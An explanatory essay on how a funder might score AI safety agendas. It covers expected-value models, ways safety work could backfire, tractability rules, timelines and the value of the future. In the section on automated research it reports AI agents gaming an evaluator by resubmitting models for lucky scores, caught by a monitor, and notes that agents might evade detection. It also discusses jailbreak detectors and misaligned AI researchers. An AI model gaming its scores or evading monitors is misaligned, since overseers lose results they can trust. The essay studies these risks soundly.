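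Agendas can also overlap, in which case adding their separate scores would exaggerate what a funder gets by supporting all of them. Suppose that two safeguards each fail 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail 1% of the time, so the second safeguard prevents 90% of the failures that the first one misses, but if they always fail in the same circumstances, the second adds nothing. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* examines seven conditions that could defeat many safety techniques at once. One is that judging whether an AI has done a task well may be nearly as hard as doing the task. Many techniques rely on feedback from people or other AI systems, so this condition could weaken several agendas together.

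**Averaging before multiplying.** The factors inside a single cell can depend on each other too. In the monitoring cell, S was 0.02 and R was 0.04. Suppose these are averages over two equally likely cases. If the problem is easy, the grant adds 0.04 to the chance of success, but R is only 0.01 because developers would have avoided most of the risk anyway. If the problem is hard, the grant adds nothing and R is 0.07. The averages are still 0.02 and 0.04, and they still give 4 units. Multiplying within each case first gives a different answer:

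0.5 × (0.04 × 0.5 × 0.01) + 0.5 × (0 × 0.5 × 0.07) = 0.0001

The true value is 1 unit. A scorer can reduce this error by estimating each case separately before averaging. Similarly, the Center for AI Safety's model in *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* multiplies a researcher's labour, productivity and relevance at each point in a 60-year career before adding up the results.

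Software can run thousands of such cases, but the user has to specify how the inputs are related. Rethink Priorities' 2023 model drew 150,000 random values for each input, independently of the others. The organisation warned that a missing correlation could reverse its conclusions. For example, if projects to reduce existential risk were more likely to backfire in futures where humanity spreads rapidly through space, their expected value could become massively negative. Even without such a correlation, when the model included a very long future, its average for these projects varied between positive and negative from run to run and stabilised only after billions of simulations.

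### When safety research does harm

In the calculations so far, the worst a grant could do was nothing. But safety research can also make a catastrophe more likely, so each scenario needs a term for harm:

net value in a scenario = S × A × R × V − H

H is the expected increase in catastrophe risk that the grant causes, weighted by V, as the benefit is. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* describes several possible causes. Safety work can improve AI capabilities directly, or draw money and talented people into AI. According to the list, safety activity contributed to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Weak research can give a false sense of security, and activism can turn people against the cause. The list gives a probability of about 60%, with little confidence, that AI safety efforts have been net positive so far.

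*Assessment of AI safety agendas* proposes adding this uncertainty to the usual scores for scale, solvability and neglectedness. A comment on the post reports the placeholder values in Rethink Priorities' model for a very large project to reduce the risk of misaligned AI. The project has a 97.3% chance of no effect. If it does have an effect, it has a 70% chance of helping and a 30% chance of doing harm, and the harm is 30% as large as the benefit. On those figures, expected harm cancels about 13% of the expected benefit. If the harm were as large as the benefit, it would cancel about 43%. The commenter notes that nearly all the estimates turned negative when the model gave extra weight to avoiding bad outcomes. This shows that a risk-averse funder may reject a grant with a positive expected value, though placeholder values are not evidence about any real project.

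#### Faster capabilities

Research that speeds up AI progress changes P, because it moves probability from later scenarios to earlier ones. Suppose that catastrophe has a 20% probability in the short scenario and a 10% probability in the long one. If an interpretability grant helps developers build stronger models and moves 0.1 percentage points of probability from long to short, the cost is:

0.001 × (0.20 − 0.10) = 0.0001

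This one unit would reduce interpretability's value under the balanced forecast from 2.8 to 1.8 and put it last. A shift of that size would be a large effect for a $10 million grant if AI companies would soon have made the same discovery themselves. The scorer should count only the acceleration that would not have happened otherwise, just as S includes only the extra chance of success.

#### Earlier deployment

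Dai's argument concerns research that never makes a model more capable. He calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and illegible if they can't or if they tend to overlook it. The argument runs as follows:

1. Leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI system while they can see a serious unsolved problem.
2. Solving the legible problems therefore brings deployment forward.
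3. Earlier deployment leaves less time to solve the illegible problems, which leaders don't see as a reason to wait.
4. Work on legible problems may therefore have little value, or even negative value.

Dai concludes that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then hold back until someone solves it. For the foundation, this means a problem's legibility can raise both A and H. A company will readily install a monitor for dangers its managers understand, but it may also treat the monitor as permission to deploy.

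One reply is that working on legible problems can be a necessary step towards solving illegible ones. In a version Dai attributes to Christiano, researchers may need to learn how to align current models before they can align systems too capable for people to judge. They might do this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Dai responds that there may be still less legible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on. Another commenter distrusts Dai's argument because it implies that useful work is harmful if other people will react badly to it. Dai answers that researchers who make AI more capable could defend their work in the same way.

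The premise that leaders would wait is also open to challenge. If competition would push a company to deploy despite a known danger, solving the problem doesn't bring deployment forward and makes the deployed system safer. The monitoring cell shows how much depends on this. Because S is 0.02 and A is 0.5, there is a 1% chance that the grant leads to a monitor that developers adopt and would not otherwise have had. Suppose that such a monitor lowers catastrophe risk by 4 percentage points if the company would have deployed anyway. If the company would otherwise have waited and fixed other problems, the monitor raises the risk by 6 points. With a probability q that the company would have waited, the average reduction in percentage points is:

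4 × (1 − q) − 6 × q = 4 − 10q

The grant does more harm than good if q is above 0.4. Even a q of 0.2 cuts the score from 4 units to 2. Monitoring's value under the early forecast then falls from 2.8 to 1.8, which moves it from first place to last.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to doubt that companies will wait. It models two firms that each choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the more advanced firm's capability exceeds the level that safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If that risk grows only slowly as capability exceeds safety, racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by slowing down alone. In that case, two firms that start level at the safety limit have no equilibrium in which both keep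 to a safe pace permanently. This supports a low q when firms see little danger. The model also implies that a safeguard could lead cautious firms to race if it makes racing less dangerous without speeding up safety research in general. The model is too simplified to supply a value for q, but it can suggest what to ask about a company's incentives.

#### Safer systems and larger failures

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) make the more radical argument in *AI Safety* that safety measures may make an eventual AI failure worse. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall and asks for chalk when she is four feet above the ground. The chalk would help her climb higher without preventing the fall, so giving it to her would make the fall worse. They define an AI failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. If such a failure is certain, and failures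 of more powerful systems do more damage, then a measure that postpones the first failure increases the expected damage.

Suppose that the first failure would do 10 units of damage without a safety measure and 100 with it. The measure would then have to prevent failure more than 90% of the time to bring the expected damage below 10. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can become so reliable, because it depends on fallible people and institutions and because near-perfect protection requires precise control, which causing damage does not. They add that even if AI strengthened protection and danger equally, a temporary imbalance could be disastrous.

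The comparison changes if development continues after the small failure. Without the safety measure, the world might then suffer 10 units of damage first and 100 later, for a total of 110, compared with 100 with the measure. Cappelen and colleagues accept that a later disaster would undermine their argument if it were certain to happen anyway, but they doubt that anyone can be certain of that. They add that a smaller disaster might prompt precautions that prevent the larger one. The comparison therefore depends largely on whether an early accident would make governments and companies more careful, and the climbing example doesn't show whether it would.

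Their argument also applies less clearly to measures that limit damage. Their example is handles fixed to the rock, which make a fall less likely but also let the climber slow herself if she does fall. Monitoring software could work like this if it both blocks harmful actions and shuts down an agent that has begun to cause damage. A scorer should therefore estimate how a monitor would change both the size and the date of a failure. A tool that mainly reassures managers until agents are much stronger should get a larger H than one that can still stop the stronger agents.

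## Estimating how tractable an agenda is

Tractability enters the estimate through S, the grant's effect on the chance of success in time. The 2025 survey can't supply S because its respondents gave no probabilities. Past cases are also a poor guide, because a research problem needs to be solved only once and may not closely resemble any earlier one. It is easier to guess how much the field has already spent on the problem and the range a solution's cost could fall in, so a scorer can start from those figures instead.

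### The logarithmic rule

Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* derives a rule from these two figures. It treats each problem as having a fixed difficulty D, the amount of resources needed to solve it completely. Spending less than D achieves nothing. People can estimate D fairly well for a task such as giving every child a laptop, but they may not know it to within a factor of ten for building an economical fusion reactor or writing down a concrete description of human values.

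Someone this uncertain has little reason to think D is more likely to lie between $10 million and $100 million than between $100 million and $1 billion. The simplest way to express this is to give every order of magnitude in the plausible range the same probability. If x is the lowest plausible cost and y the highest, then:

chance of success by the time total spending reaches z = log(z/x) / log(y/x)

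Suppose, with invented figures, that a solution could cost anything from $10 million to $100 billion, and that each of the four orders of magnitude in that range is equally likely, with a probability of 25%. Doubling total spending covers 0.301 of an order of magnitude (the base-10 logarithm of 2), which adds 0.301 × 25, or about 7.5, percentage points to the chance of success. Increasing spending from $100 million to $200 million therefore adds as much as increasing it from $10 billion to $20 billion.

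A fixed sum therefore achieves less as the field's total spending grows. An extra $10 million adds about 1.0 point after the field has spent $100 million, and about 0.1 points after $1 billion.

Those are the chances as someone would have judged them before the work began. A funder who knows that the first $100 million failed can rule out the cheapest quarter of the range and spread its probability over the rest. With ln as the natural logarithm, the chance becomes:

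chance from one more dollar after z dollars have failed = 1 / (z × ln(y/z))

The extra $10 million then adds about 1.4 points after $100 million of failed work and 0.2 points after $1 billion. Failure improves the prospects of the next dollar because the calculation assumes that a solution exists somewhere in the range.

A scorer with no idea of the scale of D could use a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit. The chance of success from one more dollar is then α/z, where α sets how much probability lies at very high costs. This chance is again inversely proportional to past spending, but most people would find it easier to guess a highest plausible cost than a value for α. Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, extended the rule from single problems to whole research fields. Some models that weigh short timelines against long ones also use it.

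The rule can expose a scorer's implicit assumptions. In the invented example, S for monitoring was 0.02, or 2 points, for a grant that increased the field's funding by 10 percent. If $100 million is the field's total spending to date, the range of four orders of magnitude gives an S of only 0.01. An S of 0.02 fits a range of about two orders, so the scorer should be able to explain why the cost of a good monitor is that predictable.

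### Where the rule fails

The rule suits problems whose difficulty is very uncertain. Global Priorities Project suggests checking that no tenfold range of costs has more than a 30% chance of containing D. The invented example passes this test, with a 25% chance in each order of magnitude. Securing an AI company's model weights would fail it if engineers knew the work would cost between $40 million and $50 million. The first $40 million would then achieve nothing by itself, and the next $10 million would complete the job.

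A large fixed cost causes a similar problem. If researchers can test an oversight method only by training a $500 million model, a $10 million grant is useless unless someone pays for the model. If a slow method is sure to work at a known high cost, the rule may hold while researchers look for a shortcut, but the chance of success jumps when spending reaches that cost.

The problem may also have no solution. If the scorer thinks there is a 50% chance that one exists, every chance of success calculated before the work begins is halved. Failed work then lowers the chance that a solution exists. Under the invented range, $1 billion of work would have a 50% chance of finding a solution if there were one, so failure at that point lowers the chance that one exists from 50% to about 33%. The next $10 million adds about 0.07 percentage points to the chance of success, compared with 0.2 if a solution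 were certain to exist.

### Work that has to happen in sequence

The logarithmic rule counts dollars and ignores dates, but S is the chance of success in time. Money can pay for more researchers, who can divide some tasks between them, such as testing a monitor against thousands of different attacks. Other tasks have to wait for earlier results. A theorist can't prove a theorem about a concept that nobody has defined yet. A simple model separates the two kinds of work:

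years needed = sequential years + divisible researcher-years / number of researchers

Two hypothetical agendas would each take ten researchers ten years. The first requires 1 year of sequential work and 90 researcher-years of divisible work, and the second requires 6 years and 40 researcher-years.

| Researchers | Mostly divisible agenda | Mostly sequential agenda |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 years | 10 years |
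| 20 | 5.5 years | 8 years |
| 40 | 3.3 years | 7 years |
| 100 | 1.9 years | 6.4 years |

If transformative AI arrives in five years, 23 researchers could finish the mostly divisible agenda in time, but no number could finish the sequential one. Its S would be zero at any budget, much like alignment theory's score in the short scenario. With a 20-year deadline, ten people could comfortably finish either agenda. A near deadline therefore hurts sequential work most, because extra funding can't make up for the lost time.

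Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives a more pessimistic model in *A note about differential technological development*. He supposes that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years, of which 900 divide into five-year pieces. The other 100 consist of four problems that each need 25 consecutive years of work. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time, but research that brings AGI forward by two years would make success impossible, even if it also completed much of the divisible work.

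Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, made a related claim in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* ("FAI" is friendly AI, an early name for aligned AI). He thought that building unsafe AI probably needs less sequential research than building safe AI. If so, economic growth, which supplies both fields with more researchers, could help the unsafe projects more. Christiano appears to reject the claim in an interview cited in a reply to the forum question *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research*.

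Adding researchers probably speeds up some agendas more than others. New theorists often start their own line of research instead of joining an existing one, so doubling their number adds attempts without making any of them faster. This can still be worth funding, since one attempt may succeed, but each attempt needs its minimum time. Better tools can also make sequential work divisible. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that useful research effort depends on the technology for dividing, coordinating and combining work as well as on the amount of labour. It gives teams of AI agents as an example.

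### Two groups that changed their minds

#### Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which represent a model's internal activity as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers hoped that each entry would correspond to a concept people can understand. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the team reported testing whether the tools were useful in practice.

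They tried to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2, a Google language model. Some prompts contained jailbreaks, tricks for getting round a model's safety training. For comparison, they used linear probes, simple classifiers that learn from labelled examples to recognise a property in the model's internal activity. They trained the detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different sources, which included kinds of jailbreak absent from the training set.

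The linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar examples. A detector that used a single dictionary entry couldn't fit even the training data. One that used about 20 entries could, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar examples. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. Linear probes also did worse when given only the autoencoder's reconstruction of the model's activity, which suggests that the autoencoder was discarding relevant information.

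Smith and colleagues wrote that this result alone wasn't enough to change their course. They also gave weight to negative results from other projects on detecting concepts, steering models and removing knowledge from them. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found that simple methods matched sparse autoencoders on several tasks where the autoencoders had first looked promising. This evidence is not fully independent, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of the DeepMind team were co-authors.

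The team stopped prioritizing basic research on sparse autoencoders but kept them as a tool. It said that fixable flaws are very hard to tell from fundamental ones, and it did not conclude that sparse autoencoders were useless. The same experiment raised the team's opinion of linear probes as monitors for unsafe behaviour that need little compute. A foundation that recorded only "interpretability did badly" would miss this benefit to its monitoring agenda.

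Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) says the team could have learned this much faster. The team had measured how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed a model's activity with a small number of entries. That measure improved, but nobody knew how accurate the tools had to be to be useful. The team now favours "proxy tasks", which have an objective score and track progress towards a real safety goal. It still regards complete reverse-engineering of neural networks as one possible bet, but thinks an additional researcher would usually achieve more with the pragmatic approach.

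#### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has worked on alignment since about 2003. In January 2024 it announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. In May, MIRI (2024) said it was putting policy, communications and technical governance research ahead of technical alignment research. It did not end its alignment research.

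One reason was MIRI's own record. It had begun a new research programme in 2017, and by December 2020 Soares judged that the programme had "largely failed". Some staff then found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more impressive than they had expected, and came to doubt that much time was left. In an autumn 2023 poll, most of MIRI's researchers estimated the time until AGI, with a median of 9 years and a mean of 14.6.

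The other reason was that policymakers and the public had responded better than MIRI expected to warnings about extinction. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) describes growing pessimism about solving alignment in time and relatively more hope for international agreements to halt frontier AI development. More hope for policy could have changed how MIRI ranked the two even if its view of alignment research had stayed the same.

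Lisa Thiergart, a staff member, dissented in a footnote to the January announcement. She thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term and wanted more technical work to support safety standards. A reader objected that perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever tried to form an original approach to alignment, many with similar assumptions. The reader compared them to physicists who spent decades looking for the ether, a substance supposed to carry light, before Einstein abandoned the idea.

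The logarithmic rule partly supports this objection. Failure after a small effort rules out only the easiest versions of a problem, so it is weak evidence that the problem is insoluble. The objection does less to address MIRI's worry about time, because even a sudden breakthrough has to come before the deadline. DeepMind's revision is easier for an outsider to check than MIRI's, since anyone with the models and data can repeat the comparison with linear probes, while MIRI's rests mostly on the judgement of people who had spent years on the problem.

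### AI systems as researchers

If AI systems can do safety research, an agenda may be far more tractable than its human workforce suggests. Two experiments from summer 2026 used the same model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, but had very different results.

#### Reducing failures that already have tests

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten problems, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs). Five agents worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read a survey of earlier research, proposed training methods and shared their results. For each method, they had about 30 minutes on one GPU to retrain a small language model. They could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model or train on the test data.

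An automatic evaluator scored each retrained model on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark it calculated how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the method had closed:

closed fraction = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

It then took the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A method also failed if it significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

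For all ten problems, the leading method outperformed the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. But when agents worked towards only one benchmark, the gains did not generalise.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 people who averaged 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea. On all seven problems for which people proposed ideas, the agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass it. The comparison favored the agents, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

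An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 an hour for a human researcher. Five agents working for 48 hours would therefore cost about $960, excluding GPUs, while one person working for eight hours would cost $1,200. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues warn that an agent trying harder to avoid detection could do more damage.

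In another test, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The trained model scored 65% on an alignment audit covering the ten problems, compared with 72% for the released model. That score is striking for a run that used only about 2,400 training examples, but the audit didn't cover other kinds of misalignment.

#### Answering open research questions

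*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) took the central questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data that differs from what it was built for. An agent had six days, $3,000 in model fees and access to GPUs to answer each question and write a paper. One of each original paper's authors then graded the agent's version as a conference reviewer would.

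Both reviewers rejected the papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas scored 2 and the paper on tables scored 1. The agents had managed the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and fixing broken GPU environments. Their initial hypotheses resembled the authors' early ideas. But they tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, gave up on the ambitious ones within hours and wrote long papers about negative results. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

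AI reviewers had pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started over, although both had more than half of their model budget left. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on tables with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. That agent also failed to make a novel contribution and spent its $3,000 in just over two days.

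Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Some of the project's leading researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence, and they disclose this as a possible bias. The result is evidence about mid-2026 systems on two questions. The researchers plan to test newer models, and a scorer should look for later tests before assuming that the same weaknesses remain.

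#### Why cheap checking matters

Chen's agents could try a method, receive a score within hours and build on whatever worked. Kirgis's agents had no comparable score for whether a hypothesis was interesting or a dataset was adequate. An agenda gains most from today's AI research agents if it has tests that take few resources to run and are hard to pass without real progress.

| Agenda | A relatively cheap check | What the check can miss |
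|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Plant harmful actions and count how many the monitor catches | Actions by an agent cleverer than the testers |
| Interpretability | Give a model a hidden goal and see whether other researchers can find it | Goals that arise naturally and take a different form |
| Alignment theory | Verify each step of a proof | Whether the proof's assumptions fit real AI systems |

The gap in the alignment theory check is especially serious because choosing the right assumptions is much of the work. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that tasks whose answers people can't reliably judge could make automated research fail even if no AI tries to sabotage it. People and AI systems may both overlook the same systematic errors, and developers would then deploy a misaligned system believing that they had aligned it. If the research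 visibly failed to find a solution, they would at least know to wait.

Automation also changes S less than its speed suggests, because other teams can use it too. Suppose that a field has spent $100 million and that other funders will spend another $100 million during the foundation's grant. With the four-order range, and judged before the work begins, the foundation's extra $10 million adds 0.5 points. If AI made only the foundation's money ten times as productive, the grant would add 4.4 points. If it made everyone's new money ten times as productive, the grant would add only 0.9 points, because the others would already have covered more of the range. These figures are invented, but they show how a funder could easily overestimate the value of a proposal that promises to use AI agents by ignoring other teams' use of them.

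### Can AI finish what people begin?

Alignment theory's score of zero in the short scenario is based on the assumption that people have to finish the work themselves. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that AI systems could take over unfinished research shortly before or during a rapid rise in AI capabilities. Even partial progress would then be useful, because people who already understood the problem could direct those systems better and rely less on the AI's own judgement about what to study. This argument does not depend on a substantial chance of long timelines. It applies mainly to theory, since control and interpretability are more likely to have uses soon anyway.

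One reply accepts the argument but says it changes which early work is worth doing. It recommends that researchers preparing a problem for AI put off heavy engineering until AI makes it much less work, and that they seek credibility with AI companies, whose leaders may decide what their AI workforce studies. Another commenter thinks company leaders matter less, because outsiders can already use models close to the best available. Others answer that companies control most of the computing power and might stop selling their strongest models. On either view, a clear problem statement and a way to recognise a correct answer would be more useful to hand over than half-built software.

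A second objection is that the AI systems doing the work might themselves be misaligned, in which case people would be relying on them to solve the problem that makes them unreliable. This matters less for results that people can check independently, such as a proof, but people would still need to judge the choice of assumptions. A flawed theory could also mislead the AI systems that build on it.

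Another critic of the essay guesses that short timelines cut the value of long-horizon research by a factor of about ten, largely because researchers could be doing more urgent work. In the invented example, alignment theory is worth 8 units in the long scenario, so by this guess it would be worth 0.8 units in the short one. Under the early forecast, which gives the short scenario a 50% probability, theory's expected value would rise from 2.2 to 2.6 units, above interpretability at 2.3 but still below monitoring at 2.8. To match monitoring, theory would need to be worth 1.2 units in the short scenario, or 15% of its long-scenario value.

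## Weighing short and long timelines against each other

In the invented example, the best agenda changed when the foundation changed its probabilities for the three scenarios. Which scenario to prepare for also depends on how much an extra dollar achieves in each. Someone who expects transformative AI to arrive late may still do more good by preparing for an early arrival, if an extra dollar achieves much more in that case.

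Cotton-Barratt, in *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety*, gives a rule for combining the two considerations:

value of short-timeline work / value of long-timeline work = (P<sub>short</sub> / P<sub>long</sub>) × (L<sub>short</sub> / L<sub>long</sub>)

P is a scenario's probability, and L is its leverage, the expected impact of extra resources if that scenario occurs. If there are only two scenarios and the short one has a probability of 0.2, the odds are 1 to 4, so work aimed at the short scenario needs more than four times the leverage of work aimed at the long one to be worth more. At a probability of 0.1 it needs more than nine times as much, and at 0.5 any advantage in leverage is enough.

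The rule is exact only if each kind of work is useless outside its own scenario. Under the balanced forecast, monitoring gets 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 units from the short scenario and alignment theory gets 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 units from the long one, so theory looks twice as valuable. Over all three scenarios, monitoring totals 2.3 units and theory totals 3.2, which makes theory only about 1.4 times as valuable.

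The scores in the foundation's table are already estimates of leverage, so a scorer should not add a separate multiplier for neglectedness.

### Cotton-Barratt's two models

Cotton-Barratt (2015) built two models in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* to compare early and late arrival of roughly human-level AI. In the early scenario, it arrives within 20 years, and in the late scenario, it arrives during the 50 years after that.

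The direct-work model assumes that work done now does not affect how much work others do later. It applies the logarithmic rule to all the resources the problem will have received by the time people need a solution. If AI arrives early, others have less time to contribute, so each unit of work adds more value.

value ratio = probability ratio × relevance ratio × total-resources ratio

Relevance measures how useful today's work is compared with work done just before AI arrives. It tends to be higher for early scenarios, because people have a better idea of what will help. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of the inputs from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute:

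| Input | Number of estimates | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, early ÷ late | 8 | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work, early ÷ late | 5 | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
| Total resources by the deadline, late ÷ early | 5 | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |
| Work already done, late ÷ early | 5 | 3 | 1 to 10 |

With the medians, the direct-work model gives:

0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

Extra work on the early scenario is therefore worth about three times as much, even though that scenario is much less likely.

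The growth model makes the opposite assumption, that work attracts more work. Suppose, for illustration, that a field has done 100 researcher-years of work and someone adds one more. If the field then grows tenfold, its total will be 1,010 researcher-years instead of 1,000, so the one extra year has become ten. Under the logarithmic rule, a 1 percent increase adds the same amount to the chance of success whether the total is 100 or 1,000. The value of an extra year therefore doesn't depend on the deadline, and it is highest in the fields with the least work so far.

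value ratio = probability ratio × past-work ratio = 0.22 × 3 = 0.66

On this model, late-scenario work is about 1.5 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt expects the truth to lie between the two models. He thinks the growth model overvalues late-scenario work, partly because it assumes that work on each problem keeps growing exponentially until AI arrives.

The individual estimates differ so much that the medians are a weak guide to which scenarios to prioritize. Multiplying the lowest inputs of the direct-work model gives 0.17 × 0.5 × 1.4, about 0.12, while multiplying the highest gives 1.7 × 3 × 30, about 150. These extremes may combine answers from different people, so perhaps nobody believed either result. But Cotton-Barratt notes that switching from one person's estimates to another's could turn a clear preference for early scenarios into a clear preference for late ones. He concludes that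 neither kind of work is better than the other by several orders of magnitude, so an unusually good opportunity in one is often better than a typical opportunity in the other.

The value of extra work depends on one divided by total spending, so when future spending is uncertain, a scorer has to average the reciprocals of the possible totals. Suppose a late problem is equally likely to receive $1 billion or $100 billion. The average total is $50.5 billion, but extra work is worth as much as if the total were certain to be about $2 billion. Using the simple average would undervalue late work by a factor of about 25, because nearly all its value comes from the $1 billion case, in which little other work is funded.

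#### Updating the inputs

The probability ratio of 0.22 is out of date. In 2015, according to Cotton-Barratt, almost everyone agreed that AI was much more likely to come late. More than half of his 20-year early period has since passed, and many forecasts now put AI sooner. Kokotajlo's distribution, as Forethought reports it, gives a 63% chance that AI will match top human experts by January 2033. Even if the other 37% all fell in Cotton-Barratt's late period, the ratio would be 1.7, equal to the highest of the eight estimates from 2015. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which uses a more demanding definition, would still give a ratio below 0.5.

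The models' structure is still useful because a scorer can replace each input separately. The past-work ratio may also have changed. If people have now done three times as much work on early scenarios as on late ones, the ratio is 1/3 instead of 3. With equal probabilities, the growth model would then give 0.33 and favour late scenarios more strongly than it did in 2015.

Counting future spending can also change the foundation's ranking. Suppose the scorer based alignment theory's S of 0.02 in the long scenario on past spending alone, but other funders will double the total before AI arrives. Correcting for this lowers S to 0.01 and the score from 8 units to 4. Theory's value under the balanced forecast then drops from 3.2 to 2.0. If the other agendas' scores already allow for later spending, theory moves from first place to last.

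### Forethought's estimates of the future's value

Preventing an AI takeover does more good if the future it protects is better. Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor include this in leverage in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note from January. They distinguish two kinds of impact:

- **Takeover impact:** the reduction in the risk of AI takeover, multiplied by the value of a future without takeover.
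- **Trajectory impact:** the improvement in the value of a future without takeover, multiplied by the probability of avoiding takeover. Work to stop people from using AI to stage a coup belongs here.

The note compares three dates for the full automation of AI research and development. If it happens by the end of 2027, one of today's leading US companies will very likely be responsible, and governments will have had little time to prepare. By the end of 2035, society will have had about a decade to adapt to AI at today's level or above, though China could be ahead. By the end of 2045, China and the US are about equally likely to lead, and the safety field will have had 20 more years to build up resources and understanding.

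MacAskill and Taylor each estimated the value of the future at each date by multiplying four probabilities. Each probability is conditional on no AI takeover and on the world having avoided the problems in the rows above it.

| Probability of | Taylor: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% / 80% / 75% | 80.1% / 86.5% / 80.1% |
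| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics | 97% / 96% / 95% | 98.5% / 97% / 95.5% |
| Giving power to people with good enough values | 57% / 65% / 55% | 16.0% / 19.5% / 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of moral reflection or of bargaining between value systems | 50% / 55% / 40% | 34.5% / 41.6% / 40.1% |
| Published product | 0.21 / 0.27 / 0.14 | 0.044 / 0.068 / 0.043 |

Taylor's reasoning about power concentration helps explain why 2035 comes out best. For 2027 she gives the US an 85% chance of gaining a decisive advantage over every other country, with a 22% risk of a coup if it does. She gives China a 10% chance of gaining that advantage, with a 50% risk of extreme power concentration if it does. The total risk is 0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50, or about 24%. By 2035 the US coup risk falls to 10%, which more than offsets the rise in China's chance to 30%. By 2045 China's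 chance is 50%, and the total risk rises again.

By Taylor's figures, a future without takeover is worth 1.29 times as much on the 2035 timeline as on the 2027 one. MacAskill's figure is 1.54. If the two timelines are equally likely, work aimed at 2027 therefore has to reduce takeover risk by 29% or 54% more than work aimed at 2035 to have equal leverage. If a funder thinks the 2027 timeline is half as likely as the 2035 one, the reduction has to be about 2.6 or 3.1 times as large.

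MacAskill is far more pessimistic than Taylor about whether people with good enough values will hold power. This hardly affects the comparison, because a factor that is low at every date cancels out of the ratio. Changes between dates matter more, and most of 2035's advantage comes from the last two factors. If each author gave those factors the same value in 2027 and 2035, the ratios would be only 1.04 and 1.06. Taylor calls her figures for both factors guesses, and MacAskill says he is particularly unsure about reflection and bargaining.

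Forethought admits that a slightly different model, or estimates made on a different day, could easily have put the short timeline first. It treats the need to consider the future's value as more important than the numbers. Taylor's 2045 result also seems to contain an arithmetic error, since her four factors multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14. Correcting it would reduce the advantage of 2035 over 2045 from 1.93 to about 1.75 but would not change the order.

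#### Different advice for workers and funders

MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately should probably focus on shorter timelines when they work on takeover risk. Skilled people would be scarce if AI arrived soon, and there would be too little time to train many more.

The note argues that funders should aim closer to 2035 because money is easier to use when organisations have time to grow. A slower transition might also let funders pay for large amounts of human-level AI labour that people can still control. Money and staff can grow in the meantime. If they grew at the effective altruism community's past rate of about 10 to 25 percent a year, they would multiply by 2 to 6 over eight years. The forum version, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, bases the 25 percent figure on growth in committed funding between 2015 and 2021,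 excluding money from the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

The advice to funders depends on the size of the fund. Forethought doubts that the field could usefully absorb tens of billions of dollars before an early arrival of advanced AI, but a foundation with $10 million doesn't face that problem. If it can hire a good monitoring team next month, its position is closer to that of a direct worker.

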